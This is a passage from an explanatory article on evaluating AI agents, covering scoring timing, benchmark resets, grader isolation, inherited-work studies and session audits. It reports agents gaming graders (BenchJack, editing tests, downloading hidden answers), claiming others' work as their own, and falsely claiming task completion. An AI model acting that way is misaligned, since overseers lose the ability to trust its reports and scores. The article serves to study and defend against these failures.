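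When a result becomes final depends on what the score measures. If it measures whether the new address was visible when the agent stopped, the result is final at that point. If it measures whether the address changed within 24 hours, the result is not final until the write succeeds or permanently fails, or until 24 hours have passed. Similarly, a limit of 30 actions is part of the task when the test measures whether an agent can succeed within 30 actions. If the evaluator stops at 30 actions only to save money, work that the agent has already started may still finish and change the result.

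Some evaluations meet both conditions by design, for example by using a simulator that finishes every tool call before returning its result and starts each trial from fresh state.

### Three ways to score the same actions

Casheekar and Tangirala's replay of fixed tool calls showed how one trial can affect the next. It also tested when to score a trial. A local service applied each write after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. They tested each scoring policy on 200 trials, 50 at each delay, so only the policy could make the results differ.

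| Scoring policy | Successes | The 150 delayed writes at scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the endpoint | 50 of 200 | Still pending |
| Wait for the write to settle, then score | 200 of 200 | Applied |
| Cancel the write, confirm, then score | 50 of 200 | Cancelled for good |

Scoring immediately at the endpoint and cancelling the unfinished writes both give 50 successes. The 150 failures recorded at the endpoint are premature, because every one of those writes would have succeeded. Failures after a confirmed cancellation are final, but the evaluator caused them, so cancelling is fair only if the task required the agent to finish by the endpoint. When the service instead finished each write before replying, the score at the endpoint matched the later state in all 600 trials.

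Three quarters of the cases were affected here. The proportion was the same in the replay's test of separation, where the first trial changed the second's result in 150 of 200 pairs under shared state and in none with separate namespaces or a verified reset. That proportion reflects the built-in delays, three of which were above zero, and is not a rate for real benchmarks. The replay shows that an evaluator can turn a success into a failure by scoring too early, even when the agent does the same thing.

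### What ten benchmarks document

Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed ten public benchmark protocols, covering unfinished work as well as resets. They used papers and official documentation available on 15 August 2026.

| What the documentation covers | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, or deliberate retention of state | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Work still unfinished when the agent stops | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
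| Evidence for scoring trials separately | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The largest gap is in how benchmarks handle work that is unfinished when a trial ends. RE-Bench, which tests agents on AI research tasks, lets them run long computations in the background, but its public sources don't explain what happens to processes still running when time runs out. SWE-bench documents a time limit and a cleanup option, and AgentCanary monitors system activity, but neither has a general rule that pending actions must finish before scoring. This problem doesn't arise in τ-bench and ToolSandbox, because Python functions make each relevant change directly.

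SWE-bench, τ-bench and AgentCanary are the three benchmarks with explicit evidence for scoring trials separately. Seven others have partial evidence. One of them, WebArena, can restore its own sites, but its documentation doesn't cover state outside them.

The study relied on a single reviewer and a hand-picked sample. The researchers chose five of the ten protocols because their descriptions include persistent services, long computations or system monitoring, where unfinished work is most likely to matter. The counts therefore don't estimate how common these gaps are across all benchmarks.

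An earlier audit, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, judged resets more favourably. It introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks, five of which also appear in the later review. In its detailed assessments, nine of the ten pass on clearing old state between trials. The exception is BIRD, a test of database queries, which neither protects its database file from changes nor restores it between trials. Eight of the ten pass on keeping agents away from the correct answers, but only one, MLE-bench, reports any measure of statistical significance.

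The two reviews are not fully independent, because Casheekar and Tangirala rely on the checklist's assessments for several benchmarks. For τ-bench and Cybench, the checklist is their only source on resets. They also ask for more evidence than the checklist does, so WebArena can pass the checklist's item on clearing old state and still have only partial evidence for separate scoring in their review.

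Meeting both conditions does not guarantee a meaningful score. τ-bench does well in the later review, but the checklist's developers found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks. The tasks it passes are deliberately impossible, and the grader counts an unchanged database as success.

### A record of unfinished effects

A transcript can show that an agent requested a change without showing whether the change took effect. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an open-effects record, which lists every operation or resource that could still matter after the endpoint. The harness adds an entry when an action starts something that may stay active, change later or reach another trial. An entry for the delayed address change might look like this:

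| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Run and task | Trial 17, address change |
| Initiating event | Step 6, request sent at 10:04:12 |
| Resource and controller | Customer record 88, database service |
| Observation handle | Job number 5521 |
| Effect status | Pending |
| Possible transition | Applied, failed or cancelled |
| Cross-run scope | Any trial that reads record 88 |
| Verification | Job queue checked at 10:04:13 |
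| Analysis disposition | Unresolved until the job settles |

The evaluator can use the observation handle to query the service about the job directly, without relying on the agent's description. The status stays "pending" after the service replies "accepted", because the service may not have applied the request yet. The entry also stays open after a request to cancel, until the service confirms that the write can no longer happen. The last field records how the analysis treats the effect, so marking a trial "unresolved" doesn't stop the write.

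Tool wrappers, process monitors and transaction logs can fill in most of the record automatically. The agent can report further effects, but an empty record doesn't prove that nothing is pending. Casheekar and Tangirala have not tested how much the record would capture in a live evaluation.

The evaluator has more to check when the environment gives the agent more ways to affect outside systems. For a coding task without internet access, the evaluator needs to confirm that the trial has its own container and repository, that its relevant processes have ended before scoring, and that no later trial reuses its state. An agent with open internet access can leave effects in many more places, so the evaluator has to state which of those places the check covers.

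Some effects won't settle before the results are due. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 trials, fails 30 and has 10 still unresolved. Its success rate on these trials is between 60% and 70%. If a second agent passes 55 of its 100 trials, the first agent has the higher score however the ten turn out, but if the second passes 65, the order is unknown. Dropping the ten unresolved trials would give the first agent 67%, but this assumes that slow operations succeed as often as fast ones.

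Waiting is sometimes unsafe. For example, if the pending action is a payment to the wrong person, the evaluator should try to stop it at once and record that the intervention changed the outcome.

### What shared conditions do to the statistics

Many benchmarks report pass^k, which measures how often an agent succeeds in all of *k* trials. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds in 75% of trials. If three trials are independent, the agent passes all three with probability 0.75³, or about 42%.

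Now suppose that all three trials depend on one server, which works 75% of the time, and that the agent succeeds whenever the server works. Then either all three trials succeed or all three fail.

| | Independent trials | Trials that share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per trial | 75% | 75% |
| All three pass | 42% | 75% |
| At least one passes | 98% | 75% |

The average is the same in both columns, so it can't show the problem. Sharing makes the agent look more consistent than it is and makes repeated attempts look less useful than they are.

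Most cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe them with the intra-class correlation, *ρ*, which here is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between environments. It is 0 if the environment makes no difference and 1 if all trials in an environment have the same result. With *m* trials in each environment, the design effect is

DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

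The effective number of trials is the actual number divided by DEFF. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through the case of ten observations per group with *ρ* = 0.1, which gives 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For 100 trials in ten environments, with an overall success rate of 75%, the results are:

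| *ρ* | Design effect | Effective number of trials | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | ±8 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 | ±12 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 | ±20 points |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | ±27 points |

Even a weak correlation between trials in the same environment can nearly halve the information they provide. Using more environments helps more than running more trials in each. If this correlation, *ρ*, is 0.1, 100 trials spread evenly over 50 environments provide about as much information as 91 independent trials. In a single environment, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, or 10 here, however many the evaluator runs.

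The same limit applies when an LLM grades the same answer repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 among repeated ratings on one benchmark, so ten ratings of an item gave only as much information as one or two independent ratings.

To estimate the correlation, an evaluator can run the same ten tasks in each environment and compare the pass rates. At 75% success, independent trials would give these rates a standard deviation of about 14 points, and a design effect of 1.9 would raise it to about 19. But ten environments are too few to tell these two values apart reliably. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that standard errors adjusted for grouping also tend to be too small when there are few groups. A single environment can't show how much results vary between environments.

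The design effect widens the interval but doesn't correct the average. In the earlier example of agents reading old solutions, an agent with a true success rate of 40% averaged 67% over five trials, and a wider interval would still be centred on 67%. Grouping is appropriate when the evaluation is meant to measure a connected series, such as successive tasks done by an assistant that keeps its memory. If the score is meant to describe performance from a clean start, the evaluator has to fix the reset and rerun the trials.

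### Which failed trials to repeat

Evaluators usually repeat a trial that ended because of a network fault or a provider's error. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering, allows repeats only for infrastructure failures. If evaluators also repeated trials in which the agent did badly, they would be reporting its best attempt as its usual one. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would score 78% if it were allowed up to two more attempts after a failure.

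A crash can be hard to classify because the agent's own code may have caused it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a grading framework that counts any crash or timeout in the environment running the agent's code as a failure. A trial is invalid only if the fault occurs outside that environment, such as in the container software. This rule may occasionally penalise an agent for bad luck, but it stops agents from gaining a second attempt by crashing the test.

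### Why the grader should not trust the agent's environment

Many graders run their tests in the container where the agent worked. The agent may have changed the tests, the tools that run them or the files that report the result, either by accident or in order to pass. A grade based on those files therefore depends partly on the agent's own account of its work. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* points out that telling the agent not to touch them is no safeguard, because nothing makes the agent comply.

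Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, measured how vulnerable existing benchmarks are to cheating. Their automated auditor, BenchJack, reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. The most common serious flaws were environments shared by the agent and grader, and graders that trusted output the agent could influence. The audit shows what a determined attacker can do, but not how often ordinary agents cheat.

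A favourable assessment can quickly go out of date. The checklist's assessments give SWE-bench Verified a pass for keeping agents away from the answers, but users discovered in the same year that agents could find later fixes in the version history. BenchJack also found a way to get near-perfect scores on the benchmark.

Evaluators can protect the grader in several ways, each stronger than the one before.

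| Protection | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the original tests before scoring | Passes from edited tests | Other files the agent changed or added can affect the tests |
| Add the tests and answers after the agent stops | Reading them during the task | The tests still run among the agent's files and processes |
| Copy the agent's work into a fresh container | Interference from old processes and altered tools | The agent's code still runs beside the tests |
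| Judge the output outside that container | False reports of success | Weak tests and answers that are already public |

CAISI cites SWE-bench Verified as an example of the first method, since its tasks typically restore the unit tests before scoring. CAISI also suggests adding tests that are hidden from the agent and check different values, which can expose a solution with hard-coded answers. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, uses the second method and adds its grading scripts only after the agent has stopped.

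*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up software deployments, grades their work in a fresh container. When the agent submits its work, the harness collects only the files the task asked for and destroys the live environment. It then combines those files with clean copies of everything else, starts the deployment again in the new container and runs hidden checks. This removes the agent's background processes and any changes it made outside the requested files, so an agent fails if it repaired the live system by hand without recording the repair in those files.

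### Moving the verdict outside

SplitBench goes further and separates running the tests from judging them. A fresh environment runs the agent's code on the test inputs and returns the outputs. The Oracle, a trusted program outside that environment, compares the outputs with the expected answers, which never enter the environment. A false report that the tests passed therefore has no effect. Each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, gets a new environment, so one test or group can't affect the next.

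Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from existing benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. When SplitBench and the original graders scored the same work, they agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passed.

They also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. In a harder test, an AI attacker could read all the grading code but not the expected answers, and SplitBench rejected 126 of its 168 completed attempts. Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none came from a flaw in SplitBench. Regression tests, which check that existing features still work, are a partial exception to the design. In 87 of the 112 tasks converted from one benchmark, SplitBench still accepts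 the original test program's reported results for regression tests.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of separation in *BenchShield*. They divide the integrity of a score into seven parts and find that a separate grading environment removes most of the exposure in four of them. Separation doesn't help when a grader treats a crash as a pass, or when the tests accept work that doesn't solve the task.

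A flawed design is also hard to patch. Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark and then audited it again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but new ones succeeded, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. Those four had better isolation from the start, and after three rounds of repairs, fewer than 10% of their tasks remained exploitable.

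Before copying an agent's work into a fresh container, the harness should stop the agent's processes, because copying files while a program is still writing them may capture only part of the result. It also has to check any outside service for pending requests, since destroying the old container won't cancel them.

Some outcomes can't be copied, so SplitBench can't grade a task whose result is a running server, and it excludes tasks with speed targets. When a task involves an outside service, the grader can read the service's own records. *Claw-Eval* combines the agent's transcript with a snapshot of the final environment and logs of the requests the services received. In the address example, such a log would confirm that the request arrived, but the grader would still have to query the database to find out whether the address had changed.

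## Testing agents on inherited work and across a series of tasks

Resetting to a clean state suits agents that will start each task fresh, but many agents will work from existing state. For example, a user returns to a project that an agent declared finished last week, one agent takes over another's half-written code, or an assistant keeps its notes and files for months. Evaluations for these uses should include existing state, because the agents will rarely start clean. The evaluator controls this state, unlike accidental leftovers, by selecting it, saving it and giving every trial an identical copy.

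### How SWE-Residual builds its starting states

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, tested whether coding agents can finish work that another agent wrongly submitted as complete. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. DeepSWE has long programming tasks in code repositories, and Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks that can involve a whole machine. Both score the result with tests that the agent can't see.

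Three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B and GLM-5.3) first attempted the tasks from a clean start, with up to eight hours per run. The researchers kept a run only if the agent declared the task complete, the hidden tests failed, the agent had made real changes, and no infrastructure fault had ended the run. Two human reviewers then independently checked each remaining run, using the request, the changes and a model-written summary of the run. They rejected work that was not a coherent attempt at the task, and tasks whose hidden tests did not match the request.

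This left 207 candidates, which the researchers rebuilt. For DeepSWE, they applied the saved changes to the original repository without committing them. For Terminal-Bench, they replayed the recorded commands on a fresh machine and saved a checkpoint that included running processes. They excluded nine candidates because the rebuild failed, the environment was unusable, or the hidden tests no longer gave a valid failure. The final 198 states come from 111 tasks: 165 from 90 DeepSWE tasks and 33 from 21 Terminal-Bench tasks.

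Many of these states look almost finished. The median DeepSWE state adds 1,164 lines, changes nine files and passes 98.4% of the hidden tests.

The evaluated agent receives the original request and the rebuilt state. Nobody tells it that an earlier attempt exists or that it failed, and it doesn't see the predecessor's transcript. It can still find traces of that attempt. On DeepSWE, `git status` and `git diff` show the inherited changes as uncommitted edits, and the predecessor's tests and notes remain in the folder. The agent may discard the inherited work and start again.

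Each agent also attempts the same tasks from a clean start, with the same request, prompt, harness and limits. When a task has several inherited states, the researchers first average the results across those states, so every task counts equally.

### Results for five agents

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Fall | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
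| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 | 47.6% | 14.3% | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 | 38.1% | 14.3% | 23.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 | 71.4% | 36.5% | 34.9 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 | 42.9% | 20.6% | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 20.6 |

Every agent did much worse from the inherited states, even though most of the DeepSWE work was already there. The ranking on DeepSWE also changed. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points from a clean start but lost to it by 15.2 points from inherited work. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-6-Sol led in both conditions. With only 21 tasks, each accounts for almost five points, so the order of the other four agents is uncertain.

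Qwen-3.8-Flash had the smallest absolute drop partly because its clean-start score was the lowest. But it also kept the largest share of its clean-start score on DeepSWE, at 60%, compared with 51% for GPT-6-Sol and 22% to 28% for the others, so the reversal holds in relative terms too.

Li and colleagues also did an analysis limited to tasks that an agent had solved from a clean start. The three agents in this analysis failed 62% to 81% of those tasks when they started from inherited states. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of the inherited work. Each agent had only one clean run per task, so some of the clean successes were lucky, and the agent might have failed a second clean run.

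The five models are mostly the faster, cheaper members of their families. The results don't show how far the strongest current models would fall.

### Acceptance bias

Many of these failures follow a pattern the researchers call acceptance bias, in which the agent infers what is left to do from the inherited work without checking that work against the request. In one DeepSWE task, the inherited code failed 11 hidden tests that Gemini-3.8-Flash passed from a clean start. Given the inherited code, the agent read the changes, ran the visible tests, which passed, and submitted after 43 steps without editing a file. It claimed the work as its own in its final message, writing, "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

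The table gives three measures of this pattern on DeepSWE. A "missed file" is one that the reference solution changes but the predecessor did not.

| Agent | Failed runs ending with exactly the same tests failing | Initially failing tests passed, clean / inherited | Runs that edit a missed file, clean / inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.9% | 87.3% / 23.4% | 40.5% / 6.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 76.8% | 88.4% / 27.5% | 43.5% / 9.4% |
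| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 88.2% | 77.6% / 14.4% | 45.7% / 8.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 58.9% | 84.1% / 47.7% | 41.2% / 15.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 72.0% | 72.8% / 39.1% | 47.9% / 14.6% |

The first measure partly reflects how few tests fail at the start. If only one fails, any failed run that breaks nothing else must end with the same test failing, whatever the agent tried. Just over half of the DeepSWE states have one to three failing tests. The missed files are better evidence, because an agent can edit them and still fail. Agents opened a missed file in 38% to 64% of the inherited runs, so they often read the relevant code without changing it.

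Failed runs kept 86% to 99% of the predecessor's lines, and no DeepSWE run discarded all of the inherited work. In a further comparison covering three agents, runs that kept more of the old code succeeded 14 to 23 percentage points less often. This doesn't prove that keeping code causes failure, since a successful repair usually has to replace some faulty lines.

In 11 of 30 sampled failures, GPT-6-Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it, while Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen-3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each did so in at most two of 30. An agent can therefore notice that inherited work is wrong and still fail to fix it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, scores the two abilities separately. Each agent resumes from its own failed states, and the benchmark records whether it recognises a problem and how much of the task it completes.

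### Other explanations for the fall

Agents may stop early because the code they inherit is nearly complete. The Terminal-Bench states are some evidence against this, since they pass only 47.6% of their tests on average and success still fell by at least 20 points. But these tasks have few tests each, and every predecessor had declared the work complete, so the states may have looked finished anyway. A more direct test would start agents from the same solution at several stages of completion.

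All five agents did worse on the states left by each of the three predecessors, by 19 to 52 points, so the choice of predecessor doesn't explain the fall. A shared model family made little difference for Qwen-3.8-Flash, which fell 19.3 points on the Qwen predecessor's work and 19.0 on DeepSeek's. Li and colleagues did not test work left by people.

Lack of time is also an unlikely explanation. On DeepSWE, four of the five agents took fewer steps from the inherited state than from a clean start, and GPT-6-Sol took about the same number.

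Reasonable caution is harder to rule out. An agent that finds uncommitted changes can't tell whether they belong to the user, and a careful assistant might hesitate to rewrite them. The experiment shows that agents leave faulty work in place, but separating misplaced trust from caution would require a version in which the agent is told in the prompt who made the changes.

All 198 states contain faulty work, so the drop in score does not show how much inheriting work lowers scores in general. The researchers did not test a remedy. An agent that set the inherited changes aside and started again should score close to its clean-start result, but a user may want to keep much of that work.

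### When the inherited work is already correct

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the code already includes the correct fix. Its benchmark, FixedBench, contains 200 such tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent receives the old bug report and should leave the code alone, apart from tests and comments. The agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases.

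The researchers also built 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already applied a wrong patch, so the agent should change the code. The table shows how often two models left it unchanged.

| Prompt | Correct code: Sonnet 4.6 | Correct code: GPT-5.4 mini | Wrong code: Sonnet 4.6 | Wrong code: GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
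| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

With the bug report alone, both models left wrong code unchanged at least as often as correct code. Sonnet 4.6 solved 27.3% of the tasks without a wrong patch, but only 8.7% of the same tasks when given one. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 24.4% without the patch to 5.3% with it. These results are independent evidence for acceptance bias, since they come from different tasks, models and predecessors.

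More reasoning effort had no significant effect on needless edits by GPT-5.4 mini. Permission to change nothing reduced needless edits but made both models more likely to accept a wrong patch. An evaluation of inherited work therefore needs both correct and faulty states, because an agent that always rewrites everything looks good if every state is faulty, and an agent that never edits gets a perfect score if every state is correct.

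Training may work better than prompts. *ReTerm* (2026) describes a training set of about 10,000 recoveries, in which a stronger model continues from the saved state of another agent's failed run. The examples include the failed history and a prompt to recover, so an agent trained on them would still need a separate test in which it isn't told about the failure.

### What the evaluator tells the successor

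In SWE-Residual and the basic FixedBench test, the agent has to discover the earlier work. Other studies give it more information. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, starts agents from failed Terminal-Bench runs. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupts coding agents partway through 75 tasks and has other agents take over. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) switches between a cheap model and a stronger one during a task. *ContinuityBench* can add such interruptions to existing step-based benchmarks.

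| Study | What the successor inherits | What the evaluator tells it about the earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Faulty work that an agent submitted as complete | Nothing |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | A correct fix or a wrong patch | Nothing |
| Letta | The environment after a failed run | Nothing, a summary of the actions, or the full list |
| KC and Budathoki | Code from an interrupted run | Nothing, the full event log, or notes in one of two formats |
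| Ganz and colleagues | Code from another model's unfinished run | The full history, a summary, or a notice that another agent worked on the task |
| *ContinuityBench* | The live environment of an interrupted run | One of three levels of detail, starting with nothing |

In Recovery-Bench, models from 2025 or earlier averaged 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% when they started from failed runs. Inheriting the environment alone lowered their scores, adding a summary lowered them further, and the full action history lowered them most. Rankings changed here too. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on the original benchmark but third on Recovery-Bench, where GPT-5 came first.

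KC and Budathoki found the opposite. Information about the earlier run cut the median number of actions and tool outputs by 20% to 59% and raised success rates by 1 to 15 points. The overall success rates should be read with caution because 61 of the 181 interruption points came after the predecessor had already solved the task, so a successor that did nothing would score 34%. Devstral, the weakest successor, scored about the same without any history. On the 110 unfinished states, success rates were 14% to 24% without history and 24% to 28% with the best form of history.

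Ganz and colleagues help reconcile these results. They compared passing on the full history with passing on only the edited files and a short notice.

| Switch | Full history | Edited files and a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 (stronger) | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol (stronger) | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 (weaker) | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna (weaker) | 81.0% | 75.4% |

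A weaker model's history hindered a stronger successor, while a stronger model's history helped a weaker one. The other studies fit this pattern. In Recovery-Bench, all the history came from failed runs by a weaker model, and in KC and Budathoki's study, Devstral gained most from the history of a more capable Qwen model. The studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is plausible but not established.

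Starting over can be better than continuing another agent's work. When Opus 4.7 took over with Haiku's full history, a run cost $1.61 on average. The researchers calculated that abandoning Haiku's work at the same point and starting Opus afresh would have cost $0.90, including the money already spent on Haiku, with a success rate of 79.2%.

When they inherited the edited files and the notice, Opus was about 7 points below that clean-start rate and GPT-5.6 Sol was 4 points below its own. These drops are far smaller than those in SWE-Residual. The notice includes an instruction to continue solving the task, which implies that the task is unfinished and may have made the agents less willing to accept the inherited work. The models and tasks also differ, so confirming this explanation would require an experiment that adds such a notice to the SWE-Residual states.

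### Carrying experience through a series of tasks

An assistant that runs for months inherits its own earlier work, including lessons from other tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng et al., 2026) measured what an agent gains from this. The researchers arranged machine-learning tasks in nine streams of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting problems from different energy systems. For each task, the agent usually had 30 minutes to submit solutions and choose a final one, which the researchers scored on hidden data.

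Each agent worked through every stream in two arms. In the stateful arm, the same session and workspace continued from task to task, so the agent kept its conversation, code and results. In the stateless arm, every task began with a new session and an empty workspace. The tasks, their order and the time limits were the same in both arms. The first task in a stream had no history, which left 32 comparisons per agent.

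The researchers converted every result to a 100-point scale. They compared the first valid solution, the final solution and the efficiency of the search. For efficiency, they averaged the best score so far over the whole time budget *B*, counting zero until the first valid solution:

*U* = (1/*B*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*B*</sup> (best score up to time *t*) d*t*

Suppose each arm produces one solution worth 80 points, the first arm after 10 minutes and the second after 20. Their efficiency scores are 53 and 27, even though the solutions are equally good. The table shows the stateful arm's average gain over the stateless arm.

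| Agent | First solution | Search efficiency | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Keeping state made the agents faster but mostly did not improve their final scores. Averaged over the five agents, the stateful arm led by 24.0 points after a quarter of the time and by 1.2 at the deadline. Much of the gain came from reaching a first valid solution sooner. Kimi K3, for example, needed 9.5 minutes in the stateful arm and 18.7 in the stateless one. When the researchers measured time from each run's first valid solution, only Sonnet 4.6 still benefited clearly from keeping state.

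Sonnet's gain in final quality also comes mostly from two of the nine streams, discovering equations and forecasting energy data, which gained 41.2 and 18.5 points. The other seven gained about 1.2 points on average.

Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6-Sol, with three runs in each arm. Its efficiency gain varied by up to 7.1 points between repetitions. The gains of 3.0 to 7.5 points for three of the agents could therefore be largely due to chance.

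To test whether relevant knowledge produced the gains, the researchers ran fresh sessions on the energy stream and gave agents notes from earlier tasks in that stream, notes from unrelated streams, or no notes. Compared with no notes, Sonnet's final solutions were 14.7 points better with relevant notes and 14.9 points better with unrelated ones, so the relevance of the notes can't explain the improvement.

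Lessons from earlier tasks also sometimes hurt later results. In one task, Sonnet read notes that recommended a particular kind of model. It produced a valid solution in 9 minutes instead of 21, but with a larger error than after reading unrelated notes. Opus 5 once missed a deadline without submitting anything, and then made a rule to submit something within three minutes. On a later task it submitted on time but explored little, and scored 0.978, compared with 0.998 in the stateless arm. As with acceptance bias, the agent relied on earlier work without testing it enough.

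### What counts as one observation in a stream

In a stateful stream, a single lesson can affect every later task, as Opus's rule did, so the tasks are not separate trials. One stream, run once in each arm, gives one paired observation, so each agent in this study has nine observations, not 32. Qin and colleagues account for this in their averages, which they compute within each stream before combining the streams.

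The evidence is weaker when counted this way. The efficiency gain was positive in eight of nine streams for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6, and in seven for each of the other agents. If keeping state made no difference, an agent would show a gain in at least eight of nine streams about 2% of the time, and in at least seven about 9% of the time. All agents also did the tasks in the same order, so a further test should vary the order where the tasks allow it.

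An analysis of inherited starts should also group the states that come from the same task, as Ganz and colleagues did by resampling whole tasks to calculate their intervals. The 198 states in SWE-Residual come from 111 tasks, and KC and Budathoki's 181 interruption points come from 75. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* scores 196 checkpoints within 36 programming problems.

A stream can also leak answers from one task to another. In *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two mathematics competitions where a winning entry in the later one reused code from the winner of the earlier one. An agent that worked on the later competition first could learn part of the answer to the earlier one. Jin and colleagues therefore let agents learn only from competitions that the test task can't have influenced. Evaluators can guard against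 the same leak in a stream by putting related tasks in chronological order.

### Choosing a starting condition

The choice depends on how people will use the agent.

| Expected use | Starting condition | Comparison | One observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every job begins in a fresh copy of the project | Clean start | None needed | One trial |
| The agent takes over existing work | Inherited start | The same tasks from a clean start | One source task |
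| The agent keeps files or memory between jobs | Continuing stream | The same stream with a reset before each task | One stream |

When testing an agent on inherited work, the evaluator should give it exactly the information it will have in actual use. If users normally say "the last agent got stuck on this", a test without that warning is too hard, and if they usually say nothing, a test with handoff notes is too easy. Real errors are better than artificial ones if the evaluator can collect enough of them. According to *SecondChance* (2026), most recovery benchmarks use artificial errors. *SecondChance* also requires the agent to tell the user about a repair, which matters when the user believes the old work was finished.

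A series of tasks for testing a long-running assistant should include facts that change, so that the agent sometimes has to give up what it learned. In *PAST-Bench*, which tests personal agents on retained experience, an improved agent called Hermes+ made its largest gains on such tasks.

Evaluators should not pool scores from the three conditions, because the agents' ranking could then depend on the mix of trials. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 68.9% from a clean start and 15.4% from inherited work, while Qwen-3.8-Flash scored 51.1% and 30.6%. GLM-5.3-Flash has the higher pooled average if fewer than about 54% of the trials use inherited work, and Qwen-3.8-Flash does if more do. Stream results are even less suitable for pooling because they measure a gain over a reset agent and their tasks depend on one another. A developer who needs a single figure for clean and inherited starts can weight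 each score by how often that situation occurs in use, counting correct and faulty inherited work separately. The developer should publish the separate scores alongside that figure.

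## Auditing what an agent did in a session

A score shows whether a trial ended in a state that passed the grader's checks, but not how the agent reached that state. An auditor reviews the session to find out whether the agent did what it reported, whether it used legitimate means, and what it left behind.

Agents' reports are wrong often enough to need checking. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes after doing substantial work. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done",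 but it had pushed to the wrong repository.

Agents often claim success when they fail. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents on controlling robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82% of its failed episodes and Codex in 71%. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found such claims in 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. These are shares of failures, so the chance that any given claim is false is lower. If an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks and claims success in 16 of those failures and all 80 successes, 16 of its 96 claims are false, or one in six.

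An agent can report its results truthfully without revealing that it obtained them illegitimately. Zheng and colleagues describe two runs of a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records belong together. One agent used the supplied data to build a matching program. The other downloaded the hidden answers and rearranged them into the required format. Both got full marks, so an auditor would need the record of their actions to tell them apart.

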